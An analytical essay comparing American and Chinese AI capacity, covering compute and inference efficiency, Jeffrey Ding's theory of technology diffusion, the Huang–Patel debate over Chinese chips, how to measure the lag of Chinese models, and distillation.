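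Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips because domestic supply is so limited. Money is also short. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

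Capacity to run agents is growing faster than arithmetic capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, attributes most of the difference to newer chips. A companion report, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), explains the index used, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Total memory bandwidth alone has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

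### Whether efficiency makes up for chips

The main objection to the total-compute view is that a country can get more work out of the chips it has. This is plausible because a chip running a large model often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100 chip. To write each token, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory, along with the key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far that grows with every token. Serving many conversations together saves time because one read of the parameters then yields a token for each of them. But all their caches have to fit in the remaining 50 gigabytes. If each conversation is long and has a cache of 5 gigabytes, only ten will fit.

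Fetching the full 80 gigabytes at 3.4 terabytes per second takes about 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for ten tokens takes 0.3 milliseconds, so the processors are idle almost 99% of the time. If a better design makes each cache 90% smaller, a hundred conversations fit in memory, and the same chip generates ten times as many tokens per second.

Real systems do better than the first case, but they have the same problem. Venkat Somala wrote in *Ban the H20* (2025) that chips typically reach about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed when generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training. Despite its slow arithmetic, the H20 could produce up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 on some workloads. Agents make the problem worse because they have to keep a long record as they work through long tasks. SemiAnalysis describes how long conversations fill a chip's fast memory, so operators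 have to move some of the cache to slower memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also identifies memory capacity as a limit that can leave both arithmetic and bandwidth underused.

Somala concluded from this that a country with less hardware could still run more inference than its rival. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had designed multi-head latent attention, a method that shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90%. With this and other methods, its R1 model cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, by Somala's estimate, and performed comparably. If export controls left China with one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, but China used it 30 times more efficiently, China could run twice as much inference. China also had many chips in small, scattered clusters, left over from a rush to build models in 2023, that were poorly suited to frontier training but could still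 run finished models.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of 30 is doubtful. The 27-fold difference matches the two models' list prices at the time, $60 and $2.19 per million output tokens. Prices include profit, and OpenAI could charge a lot for the first model of its kind. The difference in how much work each chip did was probably smaller.

The bigger problem is that both sides can use the same methods. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described its techniques, so American companies could run the model on their own, much larger stock of chips. If they gained the full 30-fold improvement, America's lead would return to 15 to 1. If they gained only a tenfold improvement, China would be three times as efficient, but the United States would still run five times as much inference. China has to stay at least 15 times more efficient than the United States to offset a 15-fold shortage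 of chips.

Alderson, in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, makes the same point about small models that replace large ones. They save computing power, but "it's a saving both sides get", and Alderson estimates they still run about ten times as fast on Western hardware. Some improvements favor the side with better chips. Somala notes that once a smaller cache removes the memory bottleneck in short and medium-length conversations, arithmetic speed matters again and the newest chips' advantage grows.

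Somala points out that China could keep its best methods secret, which might make its efficiency advantage last longer. AI Futures doubts that such secrets would hold, because developers constantly pick up one another's techniques. Finding new techniques also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) grants that a shortage of chips can push a lab to take risks on unusual, efficient designs. But companies with plenty of compute developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, and some methods save more as training runs get larger. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. It reduces the compute needed for training but doesn't give the follower more chips to run the finished model.

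Somala's argument about older hardware has also weakened. In 2025 he estimated that a chip one generation old might give 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance, which would make China's stockpiles valuable for years. But capacity to run agents has grown rapidly, which suggests that newer chips have since improved at this work by more than the increase in their arithmetic speed. A country that can't buy them falls behind faster than a count of operations would show, though China's relatively good memory bandwidth reduces the effect.

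A simple count of chips is a less reliable measure because efficiency can help a country serve many more users than its hardware would otherwise allow, perhaps enough for everything it most needs to do. But efficiency will not reverse a large difference in compute unless the side with less has methods that the other side can't copy.

### What another copy adds

Even a secure ten-to-one advantage in AI workers may not give a country ten times the benefit. If ten copies of a model research the same problem, some repeat each other's ideas, some have to wait for another's result, and all may share the same blind spot.

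Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally good. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and if the same relationship held for larger gaps, ten times the compute would give about three times the speed. In the AI Futures model, the returns to extra research talent diminish about as steeply. Both results rest more on assumptions about how research works than on measurements of it. If they are roughly right, the American advantage in research speed is much smaller than the advantage in compute, though a country that works three times as fast as its rival would still get further ahead.

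Other work divides more easily. A thousand AI workers can handle a thousand unrelated customer complaints at the same time. The limit for this kind of work is how much of it is worth doing. A sensible company gives its first AI workers the most valuable tasks, so workers added later do less valuable ones.

Li and Bye's revenue figures suggest how soon this could matter. If AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If only 20% of the compute they project served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Either customers would have to spend several times more than the revenue trend implies, or prices would have to fall. Lower prices would hurt the companies that bought the chips but could help the rest of the economy by making more uses worthwhile, though the added uses would tend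 to be worth less than the earlier ones.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that demand for compute is likely to outrun supply if current trends continue, especially for agents that handle long tasks. Those willing to pay would bid up the price of the best models, and other users would move to smaller ones. In such a shortage, an extra chip is worth a great deal, and the country with more chips can do work that its rival cannot.

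Chip rental prices could help show whether compute or users' ability to apply it limits the use of AI. If prices stay high while suppliers add capacity as fast as they can, compute is probably the limit. If prices fall and chips stand idle in a country that still has plenty of work for them, firms and public offices have not learned to use the chips already available.

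## The view that breadth of use decides it

A country can have the best models and the most chips and still gain little if its firms and public offices don't know how to use them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has built a theory of national power around this problem. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology most widely, whether or not they had invented it. The spread took decades each time. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, he calls the AI competition a "diffusion marathon".

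Ding's question is narrower than the book's title suggests. He asks how technology put Britain ahead, if it did. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he doesn't claim to explain everything about how Britain became a great power.

### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Ding argues against an older account centered on "leading sectors", the new and fast-growing industries of each age. It holds that a country that dominates innovation in these industries earns monopoly profits from them and becomes the leading power. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, described the historical route to the top as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The usual examples are textiles and steam engines in the first industrial revolution, and chemicals and electricity in the second. A government that accepts this account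 will try to be first in advanced chips and frontier models and to stop rivals from copying them.

Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, which are useful in most sectors, matter more. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding explains that these technologies yield their full benefits only with further inventions in the industries that use them. For electricity, those inventions included better power generation, new factory layouts and household appliances.

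China is strong in electric vehicles, but better electric vehicles do not improve AI, whereas AI is changing how companies maintain the vehicles and predict their demand for power. Ding therefore tells China Leadership Monitor, in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, that electric vehicles may transform transport but are unlikely to change China's long-term economic path.

A country will find it hard to keep a general-purpose technology to itself. In Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding cited an estimate that 93% of the growth in total factor productivity in rich countries came from knowledge from abroad. (Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital.) Countries differ in how much they do with that knowledge. The resulting differences in growth are small in any one year,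 but they compound. If two equal economies grow at 3% and 2% a year, the first will be about a third larger after 30 years.

Ding grants that invention and use often go together. The country that pioneers a technology has a head start in using it, and foreigners may lack unwritten practical know-how. So the two accounts differ mainly on cases where one country leads in invention and another in use.

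### Ordinary engineers

Ding attributes differences in adoption mainly to "skill infrastructure", the education and training systems that widen the supply of engineers who can work with a particular technology. Engineers have to adapt the technology to each workplace, such as a brewery, a shipyard or an insurance office, and most of this work requires competence rather than brilliance.

Suppose a country has 1 million small firms, and adapting AI to each one takes an engineer six months. The work would take 50,000 suitable engineers ten years, while 200,000 could finish it in two and a half. A hundred more world-class researchers would hardly change either figure.

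Systems for training engineers also help people share information. Those who have learned the same methods tend to use common standards, so a solution from one factory is more likely to work in the next. They can also tell the people who improve the technology what its users need.

The institutions have changed from one revolution to the next. Ding gives examples in a roundtable on his book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Mechanics' institutes held lectures at night during the first industrial revolution, and universities set up computer science degrees during the third, in computing and communications. For AI, Ding recommends community colleges and skill certificates, as Kevin Wang (2025) reports in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*.

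### Three industrial revolutions

Britain invented most of the famous machines of the first industrial revolution and also led in using them. Ding attributes its economic leadership to how widely it used them. Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, and its trade associations supported them and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so mechanization spread through many industries. But because Britain led in both invention and use, the case does little to decide between Ding's account and the older one.

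The second industrial revolution, which Ding dates from 1870 to 1914, is a better test. Germany had the most celebrated chemists and a strong system of scientific education, yet the United States gained the most. Ding credits machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. American manufacturers in almost every branch of industry used them to make interchangeable parts, so alike that a worker could fit any of them without filing. Ding thinks this helped the United States keep growing faster than Britain or Germany. Even in chemistry, where Germans made more of the breakthroughs, Americans applied basic processes across many industries. But the United States also had more people than Germany and far more land and minerals, which could account for part of the result.

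In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many prominent Americans feared that Japan would take over economic leadership. Instead, Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s, while American productivity boomed as computers spread through the economy. Ding's best evidence is that Japan's productivity growth roughly matched America's in industries that produced information and communications technology but fell far behind in industries that used it heavily.

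The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider the Japanese case strong support for Ding, because the leading-sector account predicted a shift in power that did not happen. David Kang, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that a shift was ever possible. Kang puts Japan's population at about a third of America's in the 1990s, so Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and that its challenge was real. Its GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%.

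Those two percentages can't have been calculated using the same prices. Japan had half as many people as the United States, so with 85% of American income per head, its economy would have been about 43% the size of America's, not 71%. The higher figure probably reflects the strong yen of the mid-1990s, which raised the dollar value of Japan's output. Kang seems right that Japan was far from matching the American economy. But the size of Japan's population doesn't explain why its electronics makers kept up in productivity while the users of electronics did not.

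Kang, who calculates that Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, also blames complacency and a failure to carry out economic reforms. This explanation may partly overlap with Ding's, since firms that face little competition have less reason to reorganize around computers.

### A theory built on few cases

Ding both built and tested the theory on a small number of cases, three industrial revolutions in a handful of countries. The book also has a statistical chapter that covers more countries, but it examines only the link between training in software engineering and the use of computers, not the link between wide use and national power.

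Wei and Solingen ask how anyone could recognize a good training system before it succeeds. If the only sign of the right institutions is that the technology spread, no case could count against the theory. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which arrangements work. He says only that in each case they broadened and systematized engineering knowledge. He suggests that decentralized systems may respond faster when the demand for skills changes, but leaves this for others to investigate.

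Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but of limited use for the present, because people may not recognize a general-purpose technology until it has already spread. Green energy might end up in wider use than AI. Ding answers that there are early signs. One researcher has counted how many patent classes use a technology's vocabulary, and a study of job advertisements found machine learning more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. This answer seems good enough for AI, since firms in so many industries are already trying it.

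Drezner's complaint about timing is harder to answer. If diffusion takes decades, a shift in power begins long before anyone can observe it, and a politician who pays for training today will have left office before the benefits arrive. Ding adds another difficulty, that the benefits go to many scattered firms, whereas support for one key industry has a small group of obvious winners. But he does not accept that this counts against the theory, because he says his job was to find out how technology changes the balance of power and it is up to policymakers to act on the answer.

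### China's diffusion deficit

Ding thinks Western observers overrate China because they look mainly at what it invents. He says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. His historical example is the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country and was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a comparison of countries across nine technological domains ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them throughout the economy. In 1969 the CIA could find no major industry in which the average technology in use in the Soviet Union was as good as that in the United States or Western Europe. By the 1970s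 Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

To measure China's diffusion deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, into two groups. He counted indicators such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms as innovation, and indicators such as links between businesses and universities as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group, so a lower number is better. His Senate testimony of September 2023 gives these averages and several other comparisons. He sets out the wider argument in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024).

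| Indicator | Date of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank, diffusion | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | less than half the American rate | over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

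China's average rank is 33 places worse for diffusion than for innovation. The American gap is 15 places, so by this method both countries have a deficit, and China's is about twice as large. Average ranks are a rough measure because they don't show how far apart two countries are. The choice of indicators also matters. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, CSIS points out that different measures of digital capability imply contradictory ideas of what diffusion is. Ding uses the university count as a minimum standard for training average AI engineers, but it counts institutions, not the engineers they produce.

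A bigger problem is the age of the data. Ding listed slow adoption of industrial robots among China's weaknesses, based on reports from 2019 and 2020. In 2024 China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. China's manufacturing sector is so large that this total doesn't prove the typical factory is well equipped, but the old evidence on robots is no longer reliable. Diana Choyleva of Enodo Economics argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time.

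Some of the obstacles Ding describes are political and may last longer. Censorship and rules on where companies store data have made it hard for small Chinese firms to use foreign cloud services, and large state-owned firms have hesitated to move their data to outside clouds. Both matter because many firms would get AI through the cloud. Censorship is also hard to reconcile with models that write about any subject a user chooses. Ding thinks central direction can spread high-speed rail but works much less well for a technology that small and medium-sized firms must adapt themselves. He told Wang in April 2025 that the United States was better placed, but that it was too early to say how well China would adopt AI at scale.

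Since Ding testified, China has caught up more clearly in developing AI than in using it. In 2023 he judged Chinese language models to be "years, not months" behind their foreign competitors, but Dan Wang has since estimated the American lead at six to nine months. If Chinese firms have not improved as quickly at using AI, the diffusion deficit has grown.

Kang thinks China has far more potential to catch up than Japan ever did. With four times the American population, China needs only a quarter of American income per head to match the size of the American economy. Kang also cites Ding's own figure that higher productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's GDP is still only about 65% of America's. He reports that China's total factor productivity growth has since slowed, from 2.8%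 a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2018. Many other countries slowed down too, and economists partly blame the fading benefits of computers and the internet. China's leaders hope that AI and other digital technologies will revive growth, so they have their own reasons to care about diffusion.

### Why adoption may stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, but for reasons that have little to do with great powers. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and divides its progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and diffusion happens when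 many law firms adopt the tool. Each stage has its own obstacles, so law firms may change slowly even if models improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor think exam results and benchmarks are poor measures of how useful a model will be at work. A model may answer nearly every question on a bar exam, but lawyers spend most of their day on other things, such as finding out what a client wants. Where mistakes can injure people or take away their freedom, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators limit how fast it can spread.

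Radiology shows how AI can spread through a workplace without taking over a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. About nine years later, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists. This suggests that even an eager adopter may keep needing skilled people, at least with the models of that time. It is poor evidence that adoption is slow, since the clinic adopted AI eagerly.

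*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI could transform society gradually and still differ in kind from earlier technologies. Slow early adoption therefore doesn't prove that AI will go on resembling electricity.

### If AI can do the adapting

Near the end of their review, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly that its own self-replication drives its spread. This may be the most serious difficulty for Ding. Steam engines, machine tools and computers all needed people to install them and reorganize work around them. An AI agent that could do an engineer's whole job might study a firm's records, connect the firm's software systems and teach its staff to use the result. Given enough chips, a thousand copies could do this for a thousand firms at once.

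In the earlier example of 1 million small firms, suppose AI does 90% of the adapting. The country with 50,000 engineers now finishes in one year instead of ten, and the country with 200,000 finishes in three months instead of two and a half years. The second country is still four times as fast, but its lead has shrunk from seven and a half years to nine months. If AI does all the adapting, the number of engineers stops mattering, and the pace depends partly on how many copies of the AI each country can run. Countries would then be short of chips rather than skills, as people who hold the total-compute view expect.

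Other obstacles would remain. An AI engineer can't give itself access to a hospital's records, accept legal responsibility for a mistake, make a manager give up a department or replace a factory's old machines overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests largely on limits of this kind, so the objection weakens it less than it weakens Ding's emphasis on engineers. Some countries would still adopt AI faster than others, but the difference would depend more on laws, management and trust, and less on the training of engineers.

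Small firms could give an early sign of which explanation is right. If those without engineers start adopting AI as quickly as similar firms with engineers, skill infrastructure is becoming less important. If they stay far behind even as models become much more capable, and cost isn't the reason, Ding's mechanism probably still applies.

People who hold the frontier view also object that if AI packs a century of technical progress into less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, the first country to benefit could gain a decisive advantage before differences in adoption had time to matter. The three historical cases don't rule this out, because none of those technologies sped up invention nearly that much.

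### Economic growth and other kinds of power

Ding told the senators that his testimony on diffusion was about economic competition, meaning a state's ability to use technological change to grow faster than its rivals, and had "less bearing on other channels" through which AI could affect national security. He accepted that analysts may be right to prioritize innovation when it comes to prestige, control over global supply chains and military power.

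He added that spreading a technology can matter in these areas too, since a military may field an advanced system first and still fail to adopt it throughout its branches. But his historical evidence is about productivity over several decades, so it gives little guidance on a crisis in which one country has a new cyberweapon for six months and its rival does not.

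## Whether a country with less compute can keep up at the frontier

In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how dangerous it would be for China to have the chips to train a model like Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced a preview of Mythos a few days earlier and was keeping it from the public because of its skill at hacking. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained the model on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, and that China had plenty of compute. He said China had "already reached that threshold and beyond," referring to the amount needed to pose the danger Patel had asked about.

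Patel, who had said he was playing devil's advocate, argued that there was no threshold to reach and that "any marginal compute is helpful." More chips let a developer train a better model, reach each new capability sooner and run more copies. China might eventually train a model like Mythos, he argued, but by then American companies would have had time to repair their software. He added that a million copies of an AI hacker would be more dangerous than a thousand.

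Huang gave two reasons why a shortage of good chips would not hold China back. First, China has so much electricity, and so many powered but empty data centers, that it can "gang up" four or ten times as many older chips. Huang put China's chips roughly level with Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most current models, and said Huawei had shipped "millions" of them. Second, Huang thinks that most progress in AI comes from better algorithms, and that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

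These are reasons to think China can train a particular model, but they are little help in estimating how soon it could do so or how many copies it could run. Patel was worried about the timing and the number of copies, so both men could be right about Mythos.

Huang has a commercial interest in the answer. If China already has enough compute, selling it more does little harm. He complained in the interview that Nvidia had lost its large share of the Chinese market. Patel also saw a tension between Huang's claims that Nvidia could beat Huawei in China because its chips were better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that buyers with no better choice take what they can get, and that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. But a chip that saves researchers time also helps a developer reach the frontier, even if it does no more arithmetic.

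Some of Huang's claims are easy to check against estimates of Huawei's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Even at that output, Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. With 4 million chips in 2027, it would produce 2% as much, so it would need roughly 200 million to match Nvidia that year. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips would take 500,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips, or 25% to 40% of the 2 million that the Council assumes Huawei will make in 2026.

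Huang is right about China's electricity supply. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but China still has to get the chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Huang stretched the truth most on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

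Some evidence for Huang's view appeared three months later. James (2026) writes in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a very large site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched part of it on. Z.ai now runs several clusters of 10,000 such chips. If the chips are about as good as Huawei's Ascend 910C, each cluster matches some 3,300 of Nvidia's B200s, which is small by American standards. Cottier and Bye (2026) found in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's own flagship site in Horinger will probably stay far behind the largest American data center until at least 2028.

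### How much China would have to pool

Huang also said that China could aggregate its compute if it wanted to. What a single project would gain from this is easy to work out:

project's compute = national stock × share given to the project

Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese firms can use about 2 million B300 equivalents, and that OpenAI alone has 1.8 million. On those figures, China would have to give about 90% of its compute to one project to match OpenAI. If American users have eight times as much compute as Chinese users, OpenAI has about 11% of the American total.

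No government is likely to put all of its country's compute into one project, because almost nothing would be left for other developers or for people who use AI at work. Beijing also can't requisition all 2 million B300 equivalents. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, cites IFP research that China gets a quarter of its AI compute by renting access to foreign data centers. That leaves about 1.5 million B300 equivalents in China, so a project that took all of them would have only 83% as much compute as OpenAI. The national project that AI Futures imagined, with two-thirds of the country's compute, would have about three-quarters as much as OpenAI.

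But China doesn't need to match everything OpenAI does to match its best model. OpenAI uses about half its compute to serve customers, and final training runs accounted for 9.6% of its spending on R&D compute in 2024. If those shares still hold, and spending is a fair guide to compute use, matching the model looks much easier than matching OpenAI's total compute.

| What China would have to match | B300 equivalents | Share of China's compute |
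|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1.8 million | 90% |
| OpenAI's research and training | 900,000 | 45% |
| OpenAI's final training runs, spread over a year | about 86,000 | 4% |
| The same runs, squeezed into three months | about 346,000 | 17% |

Huang seems to be right by a wide margin on the last two rows. But a developer has to know what to train before it starts a final run. A follower can learn some of this from others, though Epoch AI points out that even MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. So a Chinese project might need close to 45% of the country's compute to reach a new capability first, but could follow others with much less.

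Chinese developers have not pooled their chips, and some work with very few. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

The amount of compute needed to keep up also keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A project that matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 and then stopped buying chips would have had 6% of OpenAI's compute two years later.

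### DeepSeek in 2024 and 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek posed the first hard test of the idea that compute decides the frontier. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. On some benchmarks it did about as well as o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which OpenAI had shown only four months earlier. American technology shares fell sharply after R1's release.

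Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its figure for OpenAI's o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is ten times higher. If that is roughly right, a company with far fewer chips nearly caught up with the leader using a tenth of the training compute.

DeepSeek needed less compute partly because it came later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling a developer's compute every 5 to 14 months. V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, came about seven months after GPT-4o, on which Epoch AI assumes OpenAI built o1. Even at the fastest rate in that range, seven months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 2.6. The rest of the tenfold difference could reflect DeepSeek's own clever designs, the advantage of knowing from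 o1 that the approach worked, or a guess for o1's compute that was too high.

DeepSeek used American chips, so its results do not show what China could do without them. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them weakened versions, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

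The Foundation for American Innovation argued that export controls had not yet had time to work. New chips take two or three years to develop and deliver, so the foundation expected China's hardware disadvantage to compound as its stockpiles aged. Nearly two years later, Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the gap in compute is still widening. It is less clear whether the gap in models is widening too. Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and estimates of the gap for late 2026 are similar.

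### How far behind Chinese models are

In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts China's lag at six to nine months, though the essay doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. In April, Chan had given Congress an estimate of "several months or more". By contrast, Stanford University researchers concluded that China had "nearly erased" the American lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

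These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because people measure the gap in different ways. One measure is the capability lag, which is how long one country takes to match a benchmark score the other has already reached. If an American model first scored 60 in January and a Chinese model first scored 60 in August, the lag at that level was seven months. Comparing the countries' current best scores is simpler, but the difference in scores can shrink while the lag stays the same. Suppose American scores rise two points a month while a benchmark is hard, and half a point a month once models get nearly everything right. A seven-month lag then appears first as a gap of 14 points and later as one of 3.5, which could be mistaken for China having almost caught up.

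Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index to avoid depending on any one test. In April 2026 it judged that Chinese models had not fallen far behind on this index, and that the time by which open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best models had stayed roughly constant.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. If a leading Chinese model comes out every four months, the lag shrinks on each release day and then grows until the next one, so two analysts could disagree by three months just because one measured later. American developers may also hold back a finished model for safety testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If they wait three months and Chinese developers don't wait, comparing release dates understates the lag by three months.

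Benchmarks can also make the follower look more capable than it is. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on popular tests and worse on everything else. Chan says the American lead extends to long tasks that agents carry out by themselves, which short exam questions barely test.

Nobody can measure the lag behind the newest American model until a Chinese model matches it. A lag of six to nine months would put the first Chinese equivalent of the Mythos preview between October 2026 and January 2027. Until then, it seems reasonable to believe that the lag is longer than a few months and shorter than a year, but not to rely much on a more exact figure.

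### Why a tenfold shortage may mean only months of delay

The leading Chinese developers are less than a year behind the leading American ones, despite having about a tenth as much compute. The frontier moves fast, which helps explain the short lag.

What a model can do depends roughly on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a follower always has a fixed fraction of the leader's training compute and uses the same algorithms. It reaches the leader's present level once effective compute has grown enough to make up the difference:

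delay in months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better algorithms also double what a given amount of compute can achieve every 14 months, effective compute grows about ninefold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is just over a year behind. If that doubling takes only five months, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year, and the same follower is a little over eight months behind.

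| Leader's advantage in training compute | Delay if algorithms improve slowly | Delay if algorithms improve fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 20 to 1 | 16 months | 11 months |

This calculation is crude. It assumes that the follower learns new methods immediately and that models improve smoothly with compute, and it uses the gap in total compute between developers as a proxy for the gap in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training gap has grown, though not dramatically, and that the best models do not always have the largest training runs. If training runs grow more slowly, a given compute shortage will mean a longer delay.

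Still, the calculation helps explain why Chinese developers have stayed about as far behind as they were in early 2025. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays constant, so does the delay, even while both sides grow enormously. The reported lag of six to nine months is near or below the lower end of what a tenfold shortage should produce, so Chinese developers need some extra help, though not a lot. Each doubling of the American advantage adds between two and a half and four months to the delay, and there is no particular number of chips at which the delay jumps.

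A sharp threshold could still exist for methods that work only in very large runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would need two and a half years to complete a run that takes the leader three months, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The follower has to train a smaller model instead and hope that newer methods make up for the difference in size.

A country with less compute can learn many methods from the leader. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less compute. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the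 training run.

Huang's argument assumes that China's researchers will do more than copy. They may, but the leading American companies pay more and can offer researchers more chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic typically earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. ChinaTalk objects that finding better algorithms also takes compute.

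### Learning from the leader's own models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives a follower the benefit of work that somebody else paid for.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text this way. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens from its R1 model to pass much of R1's ability on to smaller models, so the alleged campaign was large enough to matter.

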